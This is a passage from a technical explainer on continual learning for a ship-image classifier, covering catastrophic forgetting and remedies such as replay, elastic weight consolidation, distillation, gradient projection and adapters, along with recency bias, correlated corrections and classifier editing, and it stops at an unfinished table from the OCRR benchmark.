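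Retraining the encoder changes every embedding it produces. Engineers then have to update all the stored embeddings to match, as *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) notes. They can do so only if they kept the pictures, so an authority that saves only embeddings to save space may later lose its collection of examples. A strong shift in conditions can force retraining, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed encoder might need updating in such cases.

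### General models on specialised images

A better general encoder would make all these methods more useful, and recent models have been trained on enormous numbers of images. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov et al., 2025) tests how well that training carries over to unusual objects. It brings together 100 detection datasets, including aerial, medical and industrial images, with 564 classes that are rare on the internet. Many class names are abbreviations or technical terms that make little sense without context.

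The table compares average precision on these datasets with that on ODinW-13, an earlier benchmark with more familiar objects. The figures for SAM 3, a newer Meta model that finds and outlines objects, come from *SAM 3* (2025).

| Model | Familiar objects, no examples | Specialised objects, no examples | Specialised objects, ten examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 49.2 | 15.7 | 33.3 |
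| SAM 3 | 61.0 | 15.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | 13.3 | 9.2 |

SAM 3 is 12 points better than GroundingDINO on familiar objects but no better on specialised ones when it has only the class names. Small conventional detectors trained on all the labelled images in each specialised dataset score about 55 to 57. With ten examples per class, SAM 3 closes roughly half the gap between its starting score and theirs.

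But engineers used those ten examples to fine-tune both GroundingDINO and SAM 3, which changes the models' weights, so this was not a fast update of the kind described above. Gemini received its examples in the prompt, with its weights unchanged, and did worse than with class names alone. Written instructions about each class also lowered its score, from 13.3 to 6.1.

Gemini's figures call for some caution, because Robicheaux and colleagues give 13.3 for class names alone in one table and 5.6 in another. They also suspect that general models score badly partly because they don't report a confidence for each box, which average precision relies on. A low score may therefore reflect how Gemini reports objects more than how well it recognises them. The model is also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

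Engineers can get better results from ten examples than these baselines do. In a 2025 competition on 20 of the datasets, the winning team scored 50.1, compared with 33.3 for a fine-tuned GroundingDINO. On the aerial datasets, the team scored 51.3 and GroundingDINO scored 39.8.

A more recent test, *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026), used images closer to the coastal authority's. It tested 43 vision-language models with questions about 10,738 overhead images of military scenes, with aircraft, vehicles, vessels and sites. Without examples, the models did only moderately well. They were especially weak at complex reasoning and at locating the object a question referred to, and general models often confused airports, training grounds and launch sites. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so the models picked from a short list of answers, much as the ship classifier does. Locating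 objects matters less to the authority because its own detector already cuts out each ship, but the authority would still have to test whether a general model can tell a service vessel from a tug.

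## Retraining on new examples and catastrophic forgetting

If the encoder gives service vessels and tugs nearly the same embeddings, the coastal authority has to change the encoder itself. It can continue training the whole network on the newly labelled ships, but training only on new examples can cause catastrophic forgetting.

Researchers didn't expect the loss of accuracy to be so large. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes needed for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. Three years later, McCloskey and Cohen trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, and found that even a little training on the second set caused drastic forgetting of the first. They called this "catastrophic" because people forget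 far less. The same network can learn both sets if the training mixes them, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of room in the network.

### How one new example changes the head

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear head on a fixed encoder, leaving out the constants. Suppose the next training image shows a service vessel with embedding zₙ, and the model gives it probabilities of pₐ for an old class a and p_new for the new class. A step of size η down the gradient of the loss, −log p_new, changes the two classes' weights to

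wₐ − η pₐ zₙ

w_new + η(1 − p_new) zₙ.

Now take a tug from the old training data, with embedding zₒ. Its margin is its score for "tug" minus its score for "service vessel", or (wₐ − w_new) · zₒ. Putting the new weights into this expression gives the change in the margin:

Δmargin = −η(pₐ + 1 − p_new)(zₙ · zₒ).

The first bracket is positive, so the tug's margin shrinks whenever the overlap zₙ · zₒ is positive. Suppose η is 0.1, the model gives the service vessel a 0.7 probability of being a tug and 0.1 of being a service vessel, and the overlap is 0.6. The margin then changes by −0.1 × 1.6 × 0.6 = −0.096. If the probabilities stayed fixed, a margin of 2 would fall to zero in about 21 steps.

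In practice the steps get smaller as the model learns the new example, but the tug still loses its margin. The same step raises the service vessel's own margin over "tug" by η(pₐ + 1 − p_new)(zₙ · zₙ). If both embeddings have length 1, the tug's margin falls by 0.6 for every 1 the service vessel's margin rises. This ratio doesn't depend on the step size, so a lower learning rate only spreads the loss over more steps. The model starts out favouring "tug" for the service vessel by seven to one, and by the time it favours "service vessel" by four to one, the tug has lost its entire margin.

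*Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Lesort, George and Rish, 2021) distinguishes two causes of forgetting in the head: training changes the old class's weights, and the new class's weights also respond to old images that look similar. One of the paper's remedies, masking, updates only the weights of the correct class. This removes pₐ from the formula, so the change in the example is −0.054 and the margin lasts about 37 steps. Masking therefore slows the loss of margin but does not stop it. The paper also reports that the most recent classes ended up with larger weights and constants than the older ones, which biases the head towards them.

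### When the encoder changes too

Training the whole network adds a third cause, which Lesort and colleagues call projection drift. Engineers fitted the head to the old encoder's embeddings, but the retrained encoder produces different embeddings for the same images. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the border between tugs and service vessels ran where the first number is 3. If retraining moves the embedding of a tug image from (2.6, 2) to (3.1, 2) and the border stays at 3, the classifier labels the tug a service vessel.

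The damage depends on how the new and old classes use the encoder's features. According to *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), forgetting is worst when tasks share features but give them conflicting roles. For example, an open working deck might have been good evidence for a tug until service vessels with the same kind of deck were added. Features that the new examples don't use are also at risk, because they can fade under weight decay, a common training setting that keeps shrinking the weights.

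Engineers can limit drift by training a pretrained encoder with a very low learning rate, which *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) describes as typical practice. The head can still use a higher rate. But the low rate also makes it harder for the encoder to learn to distinguish tugs from service vessels, which was the reason for retraining it.

### Measuring forgetting

The usual measure compares a model's current accuracy on each old task with the best it ever achieved. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, write a(l, j) for the accuracy on task j after training on task l. After task k, the forgetting on task j is

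f(j) = max over l < k of a(l, j) − a(k, j),

and the forgetting measure is the average of f(j) over the k − 1 earlier tasks.

Suppose the authority's model is 90% accurate on the five original types, then learns service vessels with 80% accuracy, and later learns patrol boats. After the last update, it is 86% accurate on the original types and 70% on service vessels. If 90% was its best result on the original types, forgetting is 4 points for them and 10 points for service vessels, an average of 7. This average gives both tasks equal weight, even though one covers 99 times as many ships as the other.

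A low forgetting score may mean that the model learned little, since a model can't forget a task it never learned. Papers also use "forgetting" for other quantities. In *Miles* (2026), for example, it is the accuracy of a model trained on all classes at once minus the final accuracy of the model that learned them in steps. That difference also includes any failure to learn new classes.

### Replay

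Replay mixes stored old examples into the training on new ones. In its simplest form, the training loss is

L = L_new + L_replay,

where the second term is the ordinary loss on the old examples. In the head, a step on the tug itself raises its margin. If the model has come to consider "tug" and "service vessel" equally likely for it and rules out the rest, one step with η = 0.1 adds 0.1, slightly more than the 0.096 that the service vessel took away. The correction also grows as the tug's margin shrinks, so replay works hardest on the examples most at risk.

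The engineers have to keep labelled images, or labelled embeddings if they don't change the encoder. They may not need many, because learning something new usually takes more training than retaining it, as van de Ven and colleagues explain. Some researchers also suggest replaying only old examples that resemble the new ones. The formula supports this for the head, because a cargo ship whose embedding doesn't overlap with a service vessel's loses no margin. The authority would replay tugs and ferries first.

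Training on synthetic images from a generative model avoids storing real ones, but good generative models are hard to train, especially on complex images that arrive in stages.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Tematelewo and colleagues used on the Serengeti pictures, protects the weights that matter most to the old classes. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the loss on the new data:

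L = L_new + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the update, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Fᵢ measures the weight's importance. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the usual formula,

Fᵢ = average over old examples of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²,

which is large if a small change in the weight would greatly change the probability of the right answer. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 costs 0.5 if its importance is 4 and only 0.00125 if its importance is 0.01. Training can therefore change the unimportant weights almost freely.

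Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task. A penalty that protected all weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly, whereas EWC allowed it to learn both.

That test is easier than adding a ship type, because the ten digit classes stayed the same. According to van de Ven and colleagues, methods that penalise weight changes often struggle to learn to separate classes that arrive at different times. One reason is that the head's weights for "service vessel" have no earlier value to protect. EWC would act much like masking, because it can hold the tug weights still but can't stop the new weights from responding to tugs.

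EWC can update a model without the old images. It needs only the old weights and their importance values, which together take up twice as much space as the model. Calculating the importance values does require old images, so this must happen while they are still available. In the experiments in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images were enough for models trained on CIFAR-10.

### Distillation from the old model

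Distillation penalises changes in the model's answers instead of its weights. The engineers keep a copy of the old model and run it on the training images. Let qₖ be its probability for old class k and pₖ the updated model's, both calculated over the five old classes only and softened with a temperature. The loss is then

L = L_new − λ Σₖ qₖ log pₖ.

Learning without forgetting, which Li and Hoiem published in 2017, uses the new images for both terms of the loss, so nobody has to store old images. According to van de Ven and colleagues, this tends to work well if the new images have a similar structure to the old ones, but there is no guarantee that the new images are suitable.

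Service vessels alone would be a poor choice, because the updated model could match the old model's proportions among the five types exactly and still give a service vessel or a tug any score for "service vessel". The authority could instead run the old model on a whole day's traffic and train the new one to reproduce its outputs, with a target of zero for "service vessel". About 990 of those 1,000 ships belong to the old types, so this would protect its accuracy on tugs too. But the new model would also learn the old one's mistakes, including the wrong types it gives to any service vessels that analysts haven't yet labelled.

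### Gradient projection

Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM), the method of Chaudhry and colleagues, checks each training step before taking it. It calculates the gradient g from new examples and a reference gradient r from a random batch of stored old ones. If g · r is zero or positive, a small step that helps with the new examples won't raise the loss on the old batch, and the training uses g unchanged. If it is negative, the training removes the conflicting part:

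g′ = g − (g · r / r · r) r.

For example, if g = (1, −2) and r = (1, 1), then g · r is −1 and r · r is 2. The corrected gradient is (1.5, −1.5), which no longer conflicts with r.

The engineers have to keep labelled old examples, as they would for replay. An earlier version, GEM, checked each old task separately, which took far more computation. A-GEM checks only the average loss across the old tasks, so the loss on tugs could still rise if the loss on cargo ships fell by enough. Chaudhry and colleagues also gave their models the task each test image came from. This narrowed the choice to five classes, so a model couldn't confuse them with the other 95, but the authority's classifier has to choose among all six types.

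Other projection methods don't need the old images. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) restricts each layer's weight changes to directions orthogonal to that layer's old inputs. For a weight change ΔW and an old input x, ΔW x = 0, so the layer's output for x stays the same. This slows learning where classes look alike. In the example for the head, removing the tug's direction from the service vessel's embedding leaves 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the original gain in the new score, and it would leave none if the two embeddings were identical.

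### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the adapted layer uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A,

where α is a fixed scale, B has r columns and A has r rows. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 weights. With r = 64, B and A have 98,304 between them, a sixth as many, and with r = 4 only about 1% as many.

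LoRA needs only the original weights and no old training examples. The adapter is a small file to send to a ship or drone, and deleting it restores the original encoder exactly. While the adapter is in use, however, it changes the embeddings of ships from old classes as well as new ones. Its small size limits how the encoder can change, but nothing in the formula specifically preserves performance on old classes, so engineers usually combine LoRA with another remedy for forgetting.

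### When old images are out of reach

The five remedies make different demands on an operator whose old images are classified, deleted or too large for the device.

| Remedy | Needed from the past | Classified images | Deleted images | Images too large for the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Labelled examples | Train inside the secure network | Label new examples of the old classes | Store a small sample |
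| EWC | Old weights and their importance | Calculate importance inside the secure network | Works if someone calculated importance first | Needs space for two more sets of numbers |
| Distillation | Old model | Use unclassified images for comparison | Use new images for comparison | Needs space for a second model |
| A-GEM | Labelled examples | Train inside the secure network | Label new examples of the old classes | Store a small sample |
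| LoRA | Original weights | Train elsewhere | Works, but without protection for old classes | Store only the adapter and the original weights |

The model can be trained outside the secure network only if it is allowed to leave. A security officer would have to decide whether weights or importance values calculated from classified images are classified too. Similarly, if the law required the authority to delete certain images, a model trained further from the old weights would still be influenced by those images.

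Deleted images are less of a problem for the authority than for a researcher, because tugs and ferries still pass every day, whereas most experiments never show the old classes again. If analysts checked 50 random ships a day, they would label 1,000 in 20 days, nearly all of them from the old types. The new images would still lack conditions that didn't occur during those days, such as summer light if they were collected in January.

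### Results with pretrained encoders

In a typical test of class-incremental learning, researchers divide a dataset's classes into groups and train the model on one group at a time. They then test it on all the classes covered so far, without specifying which group each image belongs to. *Miles* compares methods that start from the same pretrained encoder. The table shows final accuracy in per cent, calculated from the paper's figures, on CIFAR-100 and CUB, a set of images of 200 bird species.

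| Training | CIFAR-100, 10 steps | CIFAR-100, 50 steps | CUB, 10 steps | CUB, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes at once | 92.9 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| New images only | 70.4 | 29.2 | 52.2 | 19.4 |
| Replay, 20 images per old class | 77.8 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
| MILES | 89.8 | 86.9 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

A pretrained encoder doesn't prevent catastrophic forgetting, and many small updates do much more harm than a few large ones. Replay helps most in long sequences of updates, but still leaves a large gap. *Miles* proposes a method, MILES, that does much better without storing images. It keeps the pretrained encoder frozen, adds a small network for each update, and compares embeddings with prototypes. The classifier has to run every added network on each image, so after 50 updates it would run 50 of them.

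Pretraining still makes a large difference. In *REDAR* (2026), models without pretraining first learned half of CIFAR-100's classes. iCaRL, an older replay method, averaged 45.4% accuracy when the other half arrived in ten steps, compared with 72.9% for training on everything at once. With the pretrained encoder in *Miles*, iCaRL averaged 87.3% over ten steps. The two tests divide the classes differently, so only part of the gain may come from pretraining. The everyday things in CIFAR-100 also suit a general encoder better than ships seen from above do.

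Simple methods can perform about as well as more elaborate ones. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) compares its own method, which stores 20 images per class, with RanPAC, which adapts the encoder only in the first step. On CIFAR-100, RanPAC ended at 86.6% and the new method at 86.5%, though each result comes from a single run.

### Local Classifier Alignment

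Tran, Vargas and Than (2026), in *LCA*, address the mismatch between a changing encoder and heads fitted to earlier versions of it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter and a new head on the latest classes, starting from the previous adapter.
2. Merge the new adapter with the earlier ones. For each number in the adapter, keep whichever change from its starting value is largest.
3. Store the average embedding of each new class and a covariance matrix, which describes how its embeddings vary.
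4. Draw artificial embeddings for every class from a bell curve with that average and covariance, and retrain all the heads on them.

The last step, Local Classifier Alignment, uses the following loss for each class:

Lᵢ = average of ℓ(z) + λ × average of |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)|.

Here ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, and z and z′ are artificial embeddings of the same class. The second term penalises a head that does well on some members of a class and badly on others. Tran and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

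They tested the method on seven datasets with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. They divided six of the datasets into ten steps and the other into five. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the steps and three runs, for four datasets and for all seven together. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are difficult for classifiers, VTAB combines different kinds of images, and Cars covers different models of car.

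| Method | ImageNet-A | VTAB | Cars | CUB | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 67.8 | 93.3 | 48.1 | 89.5 | 79.1 |
| SLCA | 45.1 | 91.1 | 74.6 | 90.2 | 80.4 |
| MOS | 67.6 | 92.4 | 71.4 | 92.3 | 83.9 |
| Merging without alignment | 66.5 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 86.7 | 80.9 |
| Merging with alignment | 75.0 | 95.2 | 76.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 |

Alignment raised the overall average by 4.7 points, so the mismatch between encoder and heads had substantially reduced accuracy. Much of the gain comes from simply retraining the heads on artificial embeddings. On ImageNet-A, retraining with the ordinary loss raised accuracy from 66.5% to 71.3%, and the extra term raised it to 75.0%. The lead over MOS is less certain than the averages suggest, because MOS did better on two of the seven datasets and its result on Cars varied by almost 20 points between runs.

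These averages are also higher than the final accuracy would be, because the early steps involve few classes. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, Tran and colleagues report an average of 85.8%. *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* (2026) reports 82.1% for training on all of ImageNet-R's classes at once, with the same type of encoder. The 82.1% is for all 200 classes, so the comparison doesn't show that learning in steps is better.

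The method suits an operator who can't keep old images. With embeddings of 768 numbers, the average and covariance take about 2.4 megabytes per class. But like stored embeddings, these statistics go out of date when the encoder changes, so the artificial tug embeddings may no longer resemble real ones. In Tran and colleagues' own analysis, the bound on the error grows as the old classes' embeddings move.

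### A 60/40 mix of new and old data

Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, tested replay after a real change in a working system. They monitored the seven software services behind an automated parking system. Their model uses each service's processor and memory usage to choose which of seven anomaly detectors to apply.

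A software update changed the services' normal behaviour, and the model's F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Weiß and colleagues then retrained it on batches with 60% new data and 40% old. The score on new data rose to about 0.65 within 4,000 to 5,000 training steps. The score on old data rose from 0.64 to 0.69 in the first 1,000 steps and stayed there for the remaining 9,000.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the old data prevented forgetting, because Weiß and colleagues report no run without them. They say they chose the 60/40 split by experiment but give no scores for other splits. They also don't explain why the score on old data started at 0.64 when the model had scored 0.69 before the update. The study covers one change in one system and simulates the operators' corrections with known correct labels.

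The split may not suit the authority. A batch of 64 images would contain about 38 service vessels, so training would constantly repeat the same 20 pictures. It would also set the model's baseline probability for service vessels at 60% instead of 1%, although engineers can correct this afterwards. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection* had plenty of new data and no new classes, so it had neither problem.

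### Retraining on everything

The most direct remedy is to retrain on all the old and new data together. According to van de Ven and colleagues, practitioners in industry tend to do this periodically, starting from scratch despite the computation required. Continuing to train the existing model on the combined data takes less computation but often gives unsatisfactory results.

Full retraining avoids forgetting caused by the order of training. The encoder and head are trained together, so they match, and the model trains on tugs and service vessels at the same time. But full retraining requires every old image, with labels that follow the current class definitions, so an operator who has lost access to those images can't use it. An operator who had to delete only some images, however, can reliably remove their influence by training from scratch on the rest, provided the pretrained encoder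 was never trained on the deleted ones.

The computing time is roughly the number of images times the number of passes through them, divided by the number of images the hardware can process per second. At 500 images a second and 20 passes, training on 50,000 ship images would take 33 minutes, and training on 100 million images would take 46 days. Starting from a pretrained encoder keeps the 33-minute figure realistic, because the engineers need to repeat only the training on ships, not the pretraining on millions of other pictures.

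Each extra day of training leaves the authority with ten more mislabelled service vessels, about as many errors as losing one point of retained accuracy causes each day. If full retraining takes a day longer than a quick update but preserves one more point, it makes up for the delay after about one day of use. If it takes 46 days longer, it needs about 46 days of use to make up for the delay, and another type of ship might have appeared by then.

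The authority could combine these methods by adding a prototype for service vessels as soon as analysts have labelled enough of them, then retraining the network on all the examples overnight or at the end of the month. The prototype would limit errors in the meantime. Each full retraining would start from the same pretrained encoder, so small losses from successive updates wouldn't accumulate.

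## Overfitting to recent corrections

An updated model can stay accurate on its original classes and still learn the wrong rule from its corrections. Suppose engineers retrain the ship classifier on 200 pictures of service vessels, all from the wind farm, and replay enough old pictures to preserve its accuracy on the five original types. The model may learn that any ship beside a turbine is a service vessel. It will then miss service vessels in harbour and mislabel fishing boats that pass the turbines. The model's retained accuracy will still look fine, because the authority's old test pictures predate the wind farm.

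A model overfits to recent corrections when it learns a rule that fits the latest examples but fails on new ones, or when it gives the latest labels too often. This differs from forgetting, in which a model loses an ability it had before. The crudest such rule is to repeat the last label regardless of the picture. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues tried this in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) on a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes. It was right 50% of the time, presumably because pictures of the same landmark often arrive together. They then trained a head on only the newest pictures. It classified 82% of the next pictures correctly, but by the end it recognised only 5% of test pictures from the whole stream.

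An operator who judged updates by the next few images would choose that head. Hammoud and colleagues propose testing on images just far enough ahead that repeating recent labels no longer helps. By this measure, the methods that retained the most old knowledge also adapted best.

### When the head favours the newest class

A network's accuracy on old classes can drop even when its features still distinguish them, because its head scores the new classes too high. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey, calls this preference for new classes task-recency bias.

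*Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reports counts of the resulting errors. The network learned CIFAR-100 in five rounds of 20 classes, with 2,000 stored pictures for replay. After the last round, it misclassified 5,360 of the 8,000 test pictures from older classes, assigning 4,027 of them to one of the 20 newest classes. It misclassified only 314 of the 2,000 test pictures from the newest classes. Replay didn't prevent the bias because each new class had 500 training pictures and each old class had about 25. Adding distillation reduced confusion among the old classes but raised the number of their pictures assigned to the newest classes to 4,314.

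Zhao and colleagues found that the new classes had much longer lists of weights, in the sense of vector length, which tends to raise their scores. Their remedy, weight alignment, multiplies the new classes' weights by

γ = average length of the old classes' weights / average length of the new classes' weights.

If the old classes' weights have an average length of 2 and the weights for "service vessel" have length 2.5, γ is 0.8. A tug that scores 3.0 for "tug" and 3.4 for "service vessel" now has its "service vessel" score reduced to 2.72, so the classifier labels it correctly again. A service vessel that scores 3.0 for "tug" and 4.0 for "service vessel" keeps its correct label, since 0.8 × 4.0 is 3.2. But a service vessel that scores 3.0 and 3.5 is now mislabeled as a tug, since 0.8 × 3.5 is 2.8.

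In the experiment, weight alignment alone raised final accuracy from 43.3% to 50.8%. Distillation alone left it at 42.9%, but the two together raised it to 59.2%. Training on everything at once gave 70.1%. Weight alignment needs no extra pictures, but it assumes that longer weight vectors give higher scores. This fails for negative scores, since multiplying one by 0.8 would raise it. Zhao and colleagues got better results when they kept all the head's weights positive.

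Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, fit the correction instead. They leave the old classes' scores alone and change each new class's score to

s′ = αs + β.

They choose α and β with the network frozen, using a balanced set of old and new pictures held out from training. To test how much of the problem lay in the head, they also retrained only the head on all the old and new pictures. This raised final accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 20%, and bias in the encoder accounted for the rest of the gap.

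This correction uses up scarce examples. Wu and colleagues reserved a tenth of the stored pictures in most tests, and a tenth of 20 service-vessel pictures is only two. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) points out that an operator with no stored pictures of old classes can't fit the correction this way. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) instead rebalances the head on artificial embeddings, much as Tran and colleagues do. A balanced set treats all classes as equally common, so the authority would still have to adjust the probabilities for a type that makes up 1% of its traffic.

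*Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) lists a simpler remedy, the labels trick, in which the training loss considers only the classes present in the current batch. A batch of ferries and service vessels then can't push down the scores for tugs. But if a batch contains only service vessels, their probability is always 100%, so the model learns nothing from the batch.

A pretrained encoder doesn't remove recency bias. In *STABLE*, Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) ran three methods with such an encoder through 100 updates on ImageNet-R. The methods finished at 27% to 39% accuracy with their usual linear heads, and at 69% to 73% with a prototype classifier, which picks the class whose average embedding is most similar to the input's. The two kinds of head differ in other ways, so recency bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, an operator can check for the bias with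 little extra work by comparing the head's answers with those of a prototype classifier that uses the same embeddings.

### When the corrections share a background

Two hundred corrected pictures may contain much less information than their number suggests. If 50 come from each of four flights, the pictures from one flight share the weather, the sea, the camera and perhaps the same few ships. Statisticians measure this overlap with the correlation ρ between two pictures from the same flight. For n pictures in total and m from each flight, the equivalent number of independent pictures is

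n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 200 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 200/25.5, or about 8.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If a feature has variance σ², its average over n independent pictures has variance σ²/n. Pictures from the same flight tend to deviate from the true average in the same direction, so their errors cancel less and the variance rises to σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n.

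| Pictures | Flights | Pictures per flight | Equivalent independent pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 50 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 36 |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 200 |

More pictures from the same four flights barely help, because the equivalent number of independent pictures can never exceed 4/0.5 = 8. In the units of the earlier prototype example, the average of these 200 pictures is typically 0.36 from the true centre in each direction, compared with 0.22 for 20 independent pictures.

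The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the real correlation differs between features. The colour of the sea may hardly change during a flight, while hull shape varies a lot. With a correlation of 0.9 for sea colour, the 200 pictures would count as about four. With a correlation of 0.1 for hull shape, they would count as about 34.

A model can learn to rely on the background in this way. If the water was grey on all four flights and blue in most of the old pictures, its colour separates service vessels from tugs almost perfectly in training. The loss doesn't favour the hull over the water, so the model may use whichever is easier to learn. If a new camera took all the corrected pictures, the model could use that camera's noise to identify service vessels in the same way.

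*Continual Feature Selection* (2022) sets up a small version of this problem. It marks the training pictures with coloured squares that correlate with the labels, changes the colours each round, and tests the model on pictures without squares. The authority could run a similar test by covering the water around the ships in its pictures and checking whether the classifier's answers change.

Experiments with video show that models can overfit to closely related images. In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (2023), frequently updated models developed strong expectations about which objects were in the current scene, and sometimes reported objects that weren't there. In *EgoAdapt* (2023), which adapted models to individual users' first-person video, training up to ten times on the same batch raised accuracy on the actions that followed. But the gain came from the 76% of cases where the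 person was still doing the same thing. When the action changed, the extra training made no significant difference.

### When analysts disagree

Corrections can also contradict one another. Suppose one analyst labels converted fishing boats that carry technicians "service vessel", another labels them "fishing boat", and the software takes one training step on the head after every label. For simplicity, assume that all these boats have the same embedding, of length 1, and that the model chooses between just these two classes. If p is the probability of "service vessel" and the step size is 0.1, each label from the first analyst raises the margin of "service vessel" over "fishing boat" by 0.2(1 − p), and each label from the second lowers it by 0.2p.

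The probability of "service vessel" starts at 50%, and 20 labels from the first analyst raise it to 79%. If the second analyst takes the next shift and also gives 20 labels, the probability falls to 31%. The classifier's answer depends on who worked last, even though the boats haven't changed. Its accuracy on ordinary tugs and ferries could stay the same, so measuring forgetting or average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

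Smaller steps reduce the swings. Shuffling the two analysts' labels together also helps, because the probability then stays near each label's share, which is 50% here. But neither change settles what the boats should be called, so the authority still needs a written rule.

### Learning from a few corrections, or just one

Pasunuru, Stoyanov and Bansal built an early benchmark for this kind of learning in *Continual Few-Shot Learning for Text Classification* (EMNLP 2021). They started with a large network trained on a standard task such as SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They collected reworded examples that such a model got wrong and sorted them by the kind of change, such as a different action. The model then learned from 15 examples of each kind, one kind at a time. The table shows its final accuracy in per cent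 on the original test and on new examples of the corrected kinds.

| Method | Original test | Corrected kinds |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 92.5 | 0.7 |
| Further training | 90.6 | 20.5 |
| Further training with important weights protected | 92.5 | 5.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.3 | 7.9 |
| Prototypes | 70.9 | 43.6 |

Prototypes did best on the corrected kinds, but performance on the original task fell sharply. The original model got nearly all the corrected examples wrong, so choosing at random between the two labels it did not pick would score about 50%, which is higher than the prototypes' 43.6%.

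Overfitting was clearer in a test on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. With prototypes made only from the corrections, the model correctly classified 89% of reviews of the corrected kinds but only 4% of ordinary reviews, down from 96%, so it had in effect learned to reverse its answers. Some of the benchmark's better results avoid this problem by assuming that the system is told whether a review is ordinary or of a corrected kind. When Pasunuru and colleagues used prototypes from both groups without that information, accuracy was 88% on ordinary reviews and about 59% on the corrected kinds. They warn that models might overfit such small sets of examples.

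Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, tried to make a single correction apply more widely by changing how the network treats a visual concept. They took one picture of a police van on a road and replaced the road with snow. Then they changed one layer's weights so that snow produced the same output as the road had. In the simplest case, a layer with weights W turns an input k into an output Wk. To make the input for snow, k*, produce the output for road, v*, the new weights can be

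W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k* · k*).

Then W′k* equals v*. For any other input k, the output changes in proportion to k* · k, so the output stays the same for an input that has no overlap with snow. The actual method also accounts for how other inputs vary.

The edit improved recognition of several kinds of vehicle on snowy roads, while ordinary further training on the same picture did not. Accuracy on 246 other pictures containing snow, from the ImageNet test set, fell only slightly, from 92.27% to 91.05%, which is three fewer correct answers.

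In another test, the team corrected a CLIP model that classified household objects as iPods when a piece of paper reading "iPod" was attached to them. One edit fixed all the errors. Further training could fix many of them, but it sometimes taught the model to associate the word with the object in the training picture. In a larger experiment with artificial changes, further training usually helped the class it used but caused more errors than it fixed in other classes.

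These edits needed more data than the single example suggests. Santurkar and colleagues used many other altered images, including some from other classes, to choose settings such as which layer to edit. The user also has to know which concept is causing the errors. An edit that makes the classifier treat shadowed decks like sunlit ones might help the authority in winter, but it wouldn't add a class for service vessels.

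More recent work mostly concerns vision-language models. *BalancEdit* (2025) uses three main criteria for an edit: it should correct the example in question, carry over to related images and questions, and leave unrelated answers unchanged. The last two conflict because an edit that affects more images is more likely to affect the wrong ones. *ReasonEdit* (2026) also tests whether an edit carries over to similar images, but those images come from two image generators. Generated images may be more typical than what a camera records over a shipping lane, so success on them is weak evidence of success on real ones.

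*Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) reports that some edits need only one sample and less than 1.5 seconds of training, but that doesn't show that they carry over to other images. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes failure to generalise as widely reported. It attributes this to the expectation that an edit will carry over directly, and proposes relying on the model's ability to combine what it has learned. Until tests on new images show otherwise, an operator should assume that a single correction fixes only the image it was made on.

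### OCRR

The Online Correction Recovery Rate benchmark, introduced in *OCRR* (Grassi, 2026), tests how systems respond to corrections that arrive one at a time, using text instead of images. One of its two datasets, Banking77, contains 77 kinds of questions from bank customers. Grassi removed ten kinds at random, prepared each system on the other 67, then gave it questions from the missing ten. With full correction, a system received the right label after every wrong answer and could make one update. After every 50 questions, Grassi tested the system on unseen questions of both new and old kinds.

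Grassi compared nine baselines with his own system, a memory of labelled embeddings. He also tested versions with limited storage. The table shows selected results, averaged over three runs.

| System | Novel-class accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
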